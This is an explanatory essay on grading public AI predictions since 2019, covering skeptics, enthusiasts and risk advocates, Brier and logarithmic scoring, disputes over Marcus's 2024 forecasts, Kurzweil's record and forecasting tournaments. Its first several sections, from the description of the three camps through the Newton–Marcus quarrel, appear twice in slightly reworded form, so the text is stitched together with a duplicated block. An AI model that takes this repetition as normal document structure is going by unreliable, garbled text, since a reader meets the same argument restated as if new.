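# How well AI skeptics, enthusiasts and risk advocates have predicted since 2019

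## The three camps and how forecasts are scored

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence since the field began, but the present argument dates from about 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and so can write. OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear of misuse, and the debate over where such models would lead moved from research seminars into newspapers. Starting in 2019 doesn't favor one side. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Gary Marcus, the technology's best-known critic, calls 2019 to 2022 a period of reliable, rapid progress.

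### Who the camps are

Critics, many of whom call themselves skeptics, have argued in public that current AI is weaker, less useful or closer to its limits than its makers claim. They include Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University, the linguist Emily Bender, and the writer Ed Zitron, who concentrates on the industry's finances. Marcus maintains that feeding language models more data and computing power brings diminishing returns and won't by itself produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work). Zitron's claims tend to be about companies. In a November 2024 talk quoted in Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, he called Meta "kind of a dying company".

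Enthusiasts have predicted fast gains in capability or large economic benefits. Many of them run or fund AI companies. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and Marc Andreessen leads a venture capital firm. Altman typically claims that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, gets predictably better with scale. He has also gone much further, promising that AI will "solve all of physics", a line Karpf quotes in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*.

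Risk advocates predict that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also began warning of this danger after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the US broadcaster NPR that time is running out to stop such a system (Kaste, 2025).

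Most risk advocates agree with the enthusiasts that AI will improve quickly. The clearest case is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a frontier AI company. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) names him as the leading "doomer" inside the industry. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts him with Huang, who calls talk of extinction nonsense. Both men head companies that profit from the AI boom, and both expect it to continue. Rapid progress therefore supports both men's forecasts about speed but doesn't show which of them is right about the danger.

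Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is harder to place. eNCA mentions him alongside the industry's accelerationists because he has long dismissed existential warnings, but he has also disparaged language models in terms that Marcus likes to quote. Marcus does not appear in eNCA's guide, which covers doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle but omits people who think the technology is oversold. Three years earlier, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated people who feared far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices instead of opposing sides.

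The sharpest quarrel over labels came in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two groups in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Outsiders, who post on social networks and write newsletters, believe that AI "is fake and sucks", while insiders, who build or study the systems, believe that it is "real and dangerous". In Newton's account, the outsiders argue that language models predict text without understanding it, that enlarging them yields less and less, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore probably never earn back its money. Newton countered that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, that technology companies planned to spend a quarter-trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, and that GPT-4 had solved the problems Marcus once used to show GPT-3's weaknesses.

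In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division a false dichotomy, because an unreliable system can still do harm. It can produce propaganda and deepfakes, or pick targets for weapons while making things up. He wrote that he expects AGI, but not soon and not from language models alone. If there were even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns, he argued, governments should start preparing now, including with a global treaty. He suspected that newer models solved his published examples because developers had trained on them, in which case the models could still make the same kind of error on other problems.

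Other skeptics objected too. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley (2024) sorted the movement into eight groups, with Marcus listed separately as a ninth entry. He found that only one group, the "neo-Luddite wing" of Zitron and a few other writers, came close to "fake and sucks". Karpf, also a skeptic, thinks generative AI is dangerous precisely because it does not work as advertised.

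I think Marcus has the stronger argument about the labels, regardless of how good his forecasts are. Newton partly concedes this by admitting in his essay that Marcus doesn't quite hold the view it associates with him.

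## The three camps and how forecasts are scored

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence since the field began, but the present argument dates from about 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore write. OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear of misuse, and newspapers began to discuss where such models would lead, a question previously confined to research seminars. Starting in 2019 doesn't favor the skeptics, since Gary Marcus, one of the best-known, calls 2019 to 2022 a period of reliable, rapid progress in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*.

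### Who the camps are

Critics, many of whom call themselves skeptics, have publicly argued that current AI is weaker, less useful or closer to its limits than its makers claim. They include Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology at New York University; the linguist Emily Bender; and the writer Ed Zitron, who concentrates on the industry's finances. Marcus maintains that feeding language models more data and computing power brings diminishing returns and won't by itself produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work). Zitron tends to make claims about companies. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu quotes a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company".

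Enthusiasts have predicted fast gains in capability or large economic benefits. Many of them run or fund AI companies. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and Marc Andreessen leads a venture capital firm. Altman typically claims that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, gets predictably better with scale. He has also made the bolder promise that AI will "solve all of physics", which Karpf quotes in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*.

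Risk advocates have predicted that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Kaste (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time is running out to stop such a system.

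Most risk advocates agree with the enthusiasts that AI will improve quickly. The clearest example is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) names him as the chief "doomer" inside the industry, and Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts him with Huang, who calls talk of extinction nonsense. Both men head companies that profit from the AI boom. When AI improves quickly, both can claim to have predicted it, but that doesn't show which of them is right about the danger.

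Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is harder to place. eNCA mentions him alongside the industry's accelerationists because he has long dismissed existential warnings, but he has also said that language models "suck". Marcus does not appear in eNCA's guide, which has headings for doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle but none for people who think the technology is oversold. Three years earlier, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated people who feared far-future risks from people alarmed by existing chatbots and deepfakes. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices instead.

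The sharpest quarrel over labels came in December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two groups in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He described outsiders, who post on social networks and write newsletters, as believing that AI "is fake and sucks", and insiders, who build or study the systems, as believing that it is "real and dangerous". In his account, the outsiders argue that language models predict text without understanding it, that making them larger brings diminishing returns, and that these limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never earn back its money. Newton countered that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He added that GPT-4 had solved the problems Marcus once used to expose the failures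 of earlier models.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division a false dichotomy. He argued that an unreliable system can still do harm, because people can use it to make propaganda and deepfakes or to pick targets for weapons. He expects AGI, but not soon and not without new ideas. He wrote that if there were even a 5% chance he was wrong about diminishing returns, governments should start preparing now, including with a global treaty. He suspected that developers had trained newer models on his published examples, and argued that a model can get those right and still make the same kind of error elsewhere.

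Other skeptics also objected to the description "fake and sucks". Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted the movement into eight groups and gave Marcus his own entry. Only one group, the "neo-Luddite wing" of Zitron and a few other writers, came close to that description. Karpf thinks generative AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised.

Marcus has the stronger argument about labels. Newton concedes in his essay that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, and that both of the essay's camps think AI could go very badly. A grader therefore has to judge each claim separately. Marcus doubts that scale alone will reach AGI, doubts the business model, and thinks the tools are already dangerous. He could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others, and each requires different evidence: test results for the first, company accounts for the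 second, and records of harm for the third.

### From a prediction to a score

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that it happens by a given date. To grade the forecast, someone must write down what counts as the event, the deadline, and who decides whether it happened. That decision is called the resolution. For example, "An AI system will score at least 90% on this named test by December 31, according to the people who maintain it" can be resolved, but "AI will transform mathematics" is too vague. Most public claims about AI have neither a probability nor rules for resolution, which makes them much harder to grade.

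The crudest way to score a set of forecasts is to count how often the forecaster's probability was on the correct side of a threshold, such as 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this count treats all forecasts on the same side of the threshold alike, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts thousands of questions, shows this with a die in its *Scores FAQ*. The true chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so averages 0.72 points a roll under this rule, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting their honest belief.

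Meteorologists had met the problem long before. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" instead of studying the weather, and proposed a remedy that now bears his name. For yes/no questions, the modern Brier score is

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of yes, and y is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original scale ran to 2, because he counted the "rain" and "no rain" columns separately.) A little algebra shows why exaggeration doesn't pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² vanishes only when p equals q.

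The logarithmic score, the main alternative, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. Higher scores are better, and they range from minus infinity for certainty in the wrong answer to 0 for certainty in the right one. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

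### An invented example

Suppose three people forecast the same four questions about the coming year. Ruth has no idea and says 50% every time. Omar makes bold forecasts, and Petra leans the same way as he does on every question but stays closer to 50%. Each cell below gives the forecast of yes, then the squared gap, then the logarithmic score.

| Question | Answer | Ruth | Omar | Petra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
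| Will an AI system reach 90% on a named mathematics test? | Yes | 50%; 0.2500; −0.69 | 95%; 0.0025; −0.05 | 80%; 0.0400; −0.22 |
| Will a named AI company go bankrupt? | No | 50%; 0.2500; −0.69 | 5%; 0.0025; −0.05 | 20%; 0.0400; −0.22 |
| Will a named laboratory release a new model by June? | Yes | 50%; 0.2500; −0.69 | 95%; 0.0025; −0.05 | 80%; 0.0400; −0.22 |
| Will AI write most of the code at a named bank? | No | 50%; 0.2500; −0.69 | 95%; 0.9025; −3.00 | 60%; 0.3600; −0.92 |
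| **Average** | | **0.2500; −0.69** | **0.2275; −0.79** | **0.1200; −0.40** |

Omar and Petra each favored the correct answer three times out of four, so they tie on a simple count. Petra does much better on both proper scores because she was less confident in the answer they both got wrong.

Omar and Ruth are harder to rank, because he narrowly beats her on the Brier score but loses to her on the logarithmic score. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the questions are independent, adding up logarithms ranks people by the probability they gave to the whole run of results. For Ruth, whose forecasts were equivalent to a coin flip, that is 0.5 multiplied by itself four times, or 6.3%. For Omar it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.3%, and for Petra it is 20.5%. If Omar had stopped at 90% and 10%, his logarithmic score would have been −0.65 and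 he would have beaten Ruth on both rules.

Ruth's record also shows the limits of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Ruth said 50% four times and the event happened twice, so she is perfectly calibrated, yet her forecasts don't help anyone make a decision. Brier wrote in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the extremes, provided that the weather bears them out. But in one series of 85 forecasts that he tabulated, rain followed only half of those that put its chance at 80% or more.

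Later statisticians split the Brier score into two parts. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces this split to work by Sanders in 1963. Calibration loss is the gap between stated and observed frequencies. Refinement loss is the remainder, and it is large when a forecaster fails to separate events that happen from events that don't. Ruth's 0.25 is all refinement loss. Omar's 0.2275 is about 0.17 refinement loss and 0.06 calibration loss. He separated the events better than Ruth did, but he was overconfident, since only two of the three events he called 95% likely happened.

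But four questions are too few to establish any of this. A perfectly calibrated person who is 95% sure of each of four answers will still get at least one wrong about 19% of the time, so Omar may have been unlucky. Many verdicts on AI pundits rest on samples of about this size.

A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a forecast made by a simple rule that anyone could follow. A forecaster who can't beat the baseline has added nothing. Metaculus uses 50% on every yes/no question. Brier used the local frequency of rain. On ten occasions, three of them wet, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, against 0.19 for the actual forecasts. The US weather agency NOAA uses a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over the baseline. Measured against Ruth's coin, Omar's skill is 9% and Petra's is 52%. But if someone could have scored 0.12 by extending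 last year's trend lines, Petra's skill measured against that baseline is zero. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI, because "no change" has been easy to beat and "the trend continues" has been hard to beat.

NOAA also warns against comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions, since some sets are easier than others. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a person who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. Brier scores therefore can't fairly compare a critic who forecasts mostly unlikely disasters with an enthusiast who forecasts close calls on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems).

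### Direction, date and confidence

Forecasts can be wrong in three ways that a single score tends not to distinguish. One is predicting the wrong direction. Zitron called Meta a dying company in 2024, but by Luu's figures its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

Some forecasts get the event right but the date wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI company leaders usually err by predicting events too early, and that their "six months" tended to mean six to 18. Critics have predicted events too late. Marcus admits that machines beat Winograd schemas, a test of whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he had imagined. Under a strict deadline, an event that happens in July instead of June scores the same as one that never happens. That seems too harsh for judging whether someone understood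 where the technology was going, but about right if somebody spent money relying on the June date. Karpf complains that leniency about dates is one-sided. Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years, and Karpf expects admirers to give Hinton full credit if it takes 10 or 20. Karpf would be less forgiving of predictions that have more power behind them.

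Dates can also mislead because a forecaster may name the single most likely year for an event and still think it will probably come later. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress toward AGI, described a most likely course of events rather than a median date (the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened). A grader who treats a most likely date as a median will fault the forecaster for a claim they didn't make.

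A logarithmic score penalizes a wrong forecast more heavily the more confident the forecaster was. In September 2026, by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted advances of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If the solution holds up, both men doubted something that then happened, but Todd's 7% would score −2.7, whereas a forecaster who meant "pure fantasy" as 0.1%, the lowest figure Metaculus accepts, would score −6.9. Marcus's own remark can't be scored because he gave no figure.

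## How loosely worded predictions are graded

Anyone who grades remarks like Marcus's "pure fantasy" has to supply what the speaker left out. The grader decides which remarks to include and rewrites each as a claim about a definite event by a definite date. If the scoring rule depends on confidence, the grader also has to guess how sure the speaker was. The grader then chooses the evidence and judges the claim against it. Two honest graders can disagree at any of these steps, even when they agree about everything that happened.

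### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven short forecasts he had posted on March 10, 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money". He said one possible caveat was o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released.

Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where many risk advocates write, regraded the list in 2025 after Marcus asked him for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted events better. This is a good way to catch empty predictions, because a prediction has little content if nobody could have believed its opposite. He then gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1.

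| Marcus's prediction | The opposite, as Habryka put it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance in leading models | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies seldom have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | Leading companies can earn a lot without worrying about rivals | 0.8 |
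| No robust solution to hallucinations (made-up statements) | None written; he thought the claim plainly true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or very few or very many winners | 0.1 |

That comes to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought a case for 4 was reasonable and a case for 5 was a stretch.

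The lowest scores mostly depend on what Marcus meant. To grade his prediction of 7–10 models, Habryka used a list of systems trained with at least as much computing power as GPT-4, and counted more than 20 from over ten companies. A social media user called lhl marked the same prediction as right and listed models from nine companies besides OpenAI, which makes ten, the top of the range, if Marcus was counting companies. Marcus conceded that his figure was too low but wanted credit because there were only about two such models when he made the prediction and his number surprised people. Readers on Habryka's forum replied that people they knew had expected dozens since mid-2023. Whether the prediction was bold depends on whose expectations the grader compares it with.

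The argument over the second line was angrier. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did introduce o1 and o3, "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Habryka considered them roughly the biggest advance since the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Marcus protested that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he had explicitly named it as a yardstick. One reader found some support for his account of expectations in a prediction market from January 2024, which gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before the year ended. If Marcus had posted "no GPT-5 in 2024, 80% sure", his Brier score would have been 0.04 against the market's 0.58. But he wrote "no massive advance" and put GPT-5 in parentheses, with a disappointing GPT-5 as an alternative, so it's hard to grade his prediction only on whether GPT-5 was released.

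The forecast would have held up under another reader's wording, which was that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale training as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same reader thought few informed people would have disagreed with that version, so although its precision made it safer to grade, it was also much less interesting.

Habryka thought every company was rushing to use AI, while Marcus replied that trials aren't adoption. Surveys showed workplace use growing by 38% to 145% a year, but adoption can grow that fast from a small base and still be modest. Nobody could have known by the end of 2024 whether it would last, either. Habryka's opposite version of the prediction also leaves out adoption that is more than modest but not record-setting, which shows that a grader who writes the opposite also decides how easy the test will be.

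Habryka counted Nvidia's large profits against Marcus's last prediction, which was that profits would be modest. One reader sided with Marcus, who had clearly meant the companies that build the models. But the leading model builders were spending more than they earned, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong whether or not Nvidia counts.

Marcus and Habryka barely disagree about what happened in 2024. Four changes in grading would raise Habryka's score from 3.25 to 6.8: counting companies adds 0.65, reading the second line as a claim about GPT-5 adds 1, not counting trials as adoption adds 1, and giving full credit on profits adds 0.9. Half credit for each of the first two lines would give 3.9, which seems about right.

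The forecaster and the grader could fix this problem by agreeing on the wording before either looks at the evidence. That takes goodwill, and in this case Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and declined to go through the rest of it.

### What a near miss is worth

Partial credit makes a large difference to scores even when forecasters write checkable claims. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but wrong on a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

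| How partials count | All 69 forecasts | The 10 made in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

The choice of grading rule matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Depending on the rule, it was either the authors' worst year or one of their best. The authors publish the raw counts with a reason for every verdict, so readers can apply their own rule. However, there is no longer a single number to quote, and the authors still grade their own predictions.

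They also argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their forecasts concern unlikely events. That's reasonable, but without a probability for each event, nobody can tell whether 48% is impressive.

Many of their misses predicted events too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked that wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. They still defend the strict deadline, arguing that it must be possible to show a forecast wrong by a set date.

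### Ray Kurzweil: 86% or 7%

The best-documented disagreement between graders is over Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast exponential progress in computing since the 1980s. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made about 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86%. Luu, who graded several well-known futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

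Some of that gap comes from the sample. Luu used a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%, but the list includes many predictions for 2019. Luu found 59 items clear enough to rate and judged 4 of them right, or 7 out of 62 with a more generous selection. Luu has since incorrectly described these as the exact predictions behind the 86% figure.

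Where the two lists overlap, the graders disagree about how widely a technology must be used for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil had predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he marked this correct because a few companies sold them and some US Army units used them. He had never claimed they would be common. Luu marked a similar item about displays in eyeglasses wrong, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. Luu is right here, since if limited use were enough, the prediction would already have been true when Kurzweil made it.

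Luu's strictness works less well on Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked it wrong because it required both, and genetic algorithms were not in wide use. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, were in wide use by then, and a reader who compared the 1999 predictions with the world of 2020 thought most people would have dismissed that idea when Kurzweil wrote it. Grading the two technologies separately would have given Kurzweil one miss and one of his better predictions.

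Assessors don't even agree on how many predictions the book made about 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the text into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people who volunteered directly gave ratings of true or weakly true 42% of the time, and a second group, recruited through another website, did so 30% of the time. These figures are a fairer check on the 86% than Luu's 7%, since they cover the same book and the same target year. They suggest that Kurzweil's score for himself was roughly two to three times too high.

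How a grader combines several people's ratings can also affect the result. In a follow-up on the predictions for 2019, 12% of the volunteers' ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 predictions rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". But averaging also introduces a bias. If eight of ten raters choose "true" (1 on the scale) and two choose "false" (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true" even though a large majority chose "true".

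A panel of independent experts reduces the influence of any one grader. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes a 2002 study in which Richard Albright had eight experts separately judge 100 technology forecasts from the book *The Year 2000*. But panels take time and money, and they can't make vague wording precise.

One commenter on the Kurzweil dispute suggested a way to measure how vague a prediction is, which amounts to a blind version of Habryka's test. Half the raters would see a prediction such as "this technology will be everywhere", and the other half its opposite. If 60% of each group agreed with the version they saw, the total would be 120%, and the wording would be too loose to score. Experiments with horoscopes have found a similar effect. The method needs twice as many raters, and they have to know enough about the subject to judge either version.

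### Claims that cannot fail

Some predictions are worded so that they come true whatever happens. A Reddit user listed Ed Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months as one of his failures. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction was true as written. Luu still left it out of the tally, because OpenAI expected its costs to exceed its revenue and so had to find more money or fail.

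Before scoring a claim, a grader can ask what would have counted as a miss, and drop the claim if the answer is "almost nothing". Dropping Zitron's claim about OpenAI is right, but it means he isn't graded on the message his readers presumably took away, which was that OpenAI was doomed. He also gets no credit for the claim being literally true.

A missing deadline has a similar effect. Zitron eventually wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated claims after that. Without a deadline, "the bubble will burst" can be proved right at any moment but never wrong. The reverse is true of "AI will never match people", so leaving both predictions open unfairly favors the first speaker over the second.

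A grader can impose several deadlines, such as one, three and ten years, and report the result for each. The forecaster may then object that they didn't choose those dates, as Kurzweil did with his critics. He argued that he had specified decades, so a prediction for 2009 that was only a few years from coming true should count as essentially correct.

### Guessed confidence and padded records

Luu infers Zitron's confidence from his rhetoric, and reads some of his more scornful remarks as at least 99.9999% sure. On the logarithmic scale, a wrong prediction at that level loses 13.8 points, while one at 90% loses 2.3. How the grader interprets tone can therefore affect the score more than everything else in the record. It's safer to score the same claims at several assumed confidence levels, such as 70%, 90% and 99%, and see whether the forecaster still beats the baseline. Sometimes the answer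 will depend on the level chosen, in which case the grader can't reach a verdict.

Easy predictions can also hide bad ones in an average score. If a pundit makes ten bold predictions at 95% confidence and gets them all wrong, his Brier score is a very poor 0.90. If he then adds 90 near-certain predictions at 99.9%, such as "the leading AI companies will still have websites", and they all come true, his average falls to 0.09. That looks far better than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time.

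Comparing the score with a better baseline reveals the trick. Someone who gave the same 99.9% to the easy claims and 50% to the bold ones would have scored 0.025. But the grader then has to choose a sensible probability for every claim without being influenced by the outcome. Luu thinks easy claims inflate Kurzweil's record, because the predictions that came true tended to be dull ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. Kurzweil shouldn't get extra credit for boldness if his bold claims are the ones that failed.

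Padding can happen by accident when claims depend on each other. A forecaster who expects faster chips can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and phones, and they will mostly succeed or fail together. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If every pair among n claims has a correlation of r, the average hit rate is only as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent claims. With Kurzweil's 147 predictions and a correlation of just 0.1, chosen here purely for illustration, that comes to about nine. Grouping related claims and giving each group a single score corrects for much of this. But it shrinks the sample, and the grader has to decide which claims belong together.

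### Grading everything someone wrote

Predictions become famous because they were spectacularly right or wrong. Luu notes that a futurist who gets 20 of 500 predictions right can build a reputation by mentioning only those 20. Kurzweil has the opposite complaint, that a critic listed only three successes and five supposed failures from his 147 predictions for 2009. Choosing whose predictions to grade can introduce the same bias. When one project asked whose record it should audit, a respondent said he could just name Marcus, because he disagreed with Marcus and expected him to look bad.

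The most thorough attempt to avoid this comes from Arb Research, a consultancy. Karnofsky commissioned it to study Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are famous for their fiction, not for accurate forecasts (*The track record of futurists seems fine*, 2022). Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find through text searches and reading. Graders put each prediction in one of three categories: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no existing trend behind it. Arb published the spreadsheet and offered readers $5 for each cell they got it to correct.

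Karnofsky reports that Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some difficult ones. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to guess how confident the writers had been.

Luu objects that these percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and argues that near misses should count as misses. Luu also found entries in the "unambiguously right" column that weren't predictions, including a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. So the Arb method greatly reduces the selection problem, but its later steps still depend on judgment.

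Grading loosely worded predictions also takes a lot of time. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, puts it at about eight weeks of one person's work, five of them spent collecting texts. To test whether a language model could extract and score the predictions, Spicer gave o1 a newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. It tended to merge related statements that people had separated, and the number of predictions it found varied from 12 to 17 between runs. The trial was tiny, and it used a model that is now old and a text with fairly explicit predictions. Newer models probably do better, but a sarcastic newsletter would be harder to grade than Asimov's article.

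### Hindsight, and warnings that people act on

Hindsight leads graders to give forecasters too little credit for predictions that came true, because they look obvious afterward, and too much for vague ones, because they seem to describe whatever happened. Arb's graders knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty, so they may have underrated how hard the correct predictions were. One of Clarke's predictions dropped to a 3 after a rescoring, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

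Opinions recorded at the time are the best protection against hindsight. The market price for GPT-5 provided such a record in the argument over Marcus. One of Armstrong's readers remembered noting in the margins of Kurzweil's book, in high school, which predictions seemed believable, and offered to look for the copy. Such records are rare and tend to cover questions that were already popular.

Better records can't fix one problem with grading warnings. If a risk advocate predicts a disaster and governments heed the warning and prevent it, the forecast turns out wrong. But a forecaster who was wrong all along can also claim that the disaster was averted. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Food production rose quickly and famine on that scale never came. Ehrlich can't claim that action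 prevented the famine, because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

A risk advocate can avoid Ehrlich's mistake by making the forecast conditional, for example by giving a 20% chance of a named kind of accident within five years if no government requires safety tests by a certain date. If a government does require the tests by then, the grader cancels the forecast instead of marking it wrong. But the most influential warnings, those that lead a government to require the tests, then never get a score. A grader can still check for the steps that should come before the disaster, such as AI systems acquiring the dangerous ability, but can't tell whether the disaster would have followed.

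## What the forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments avoid most disputes over wording because the organizers write the questions and the rules for resolving them before anyone answers. Participants also state their confidence as probabilities. The most informative tournament on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

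### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mostly experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second discussion, and everyone submitted forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

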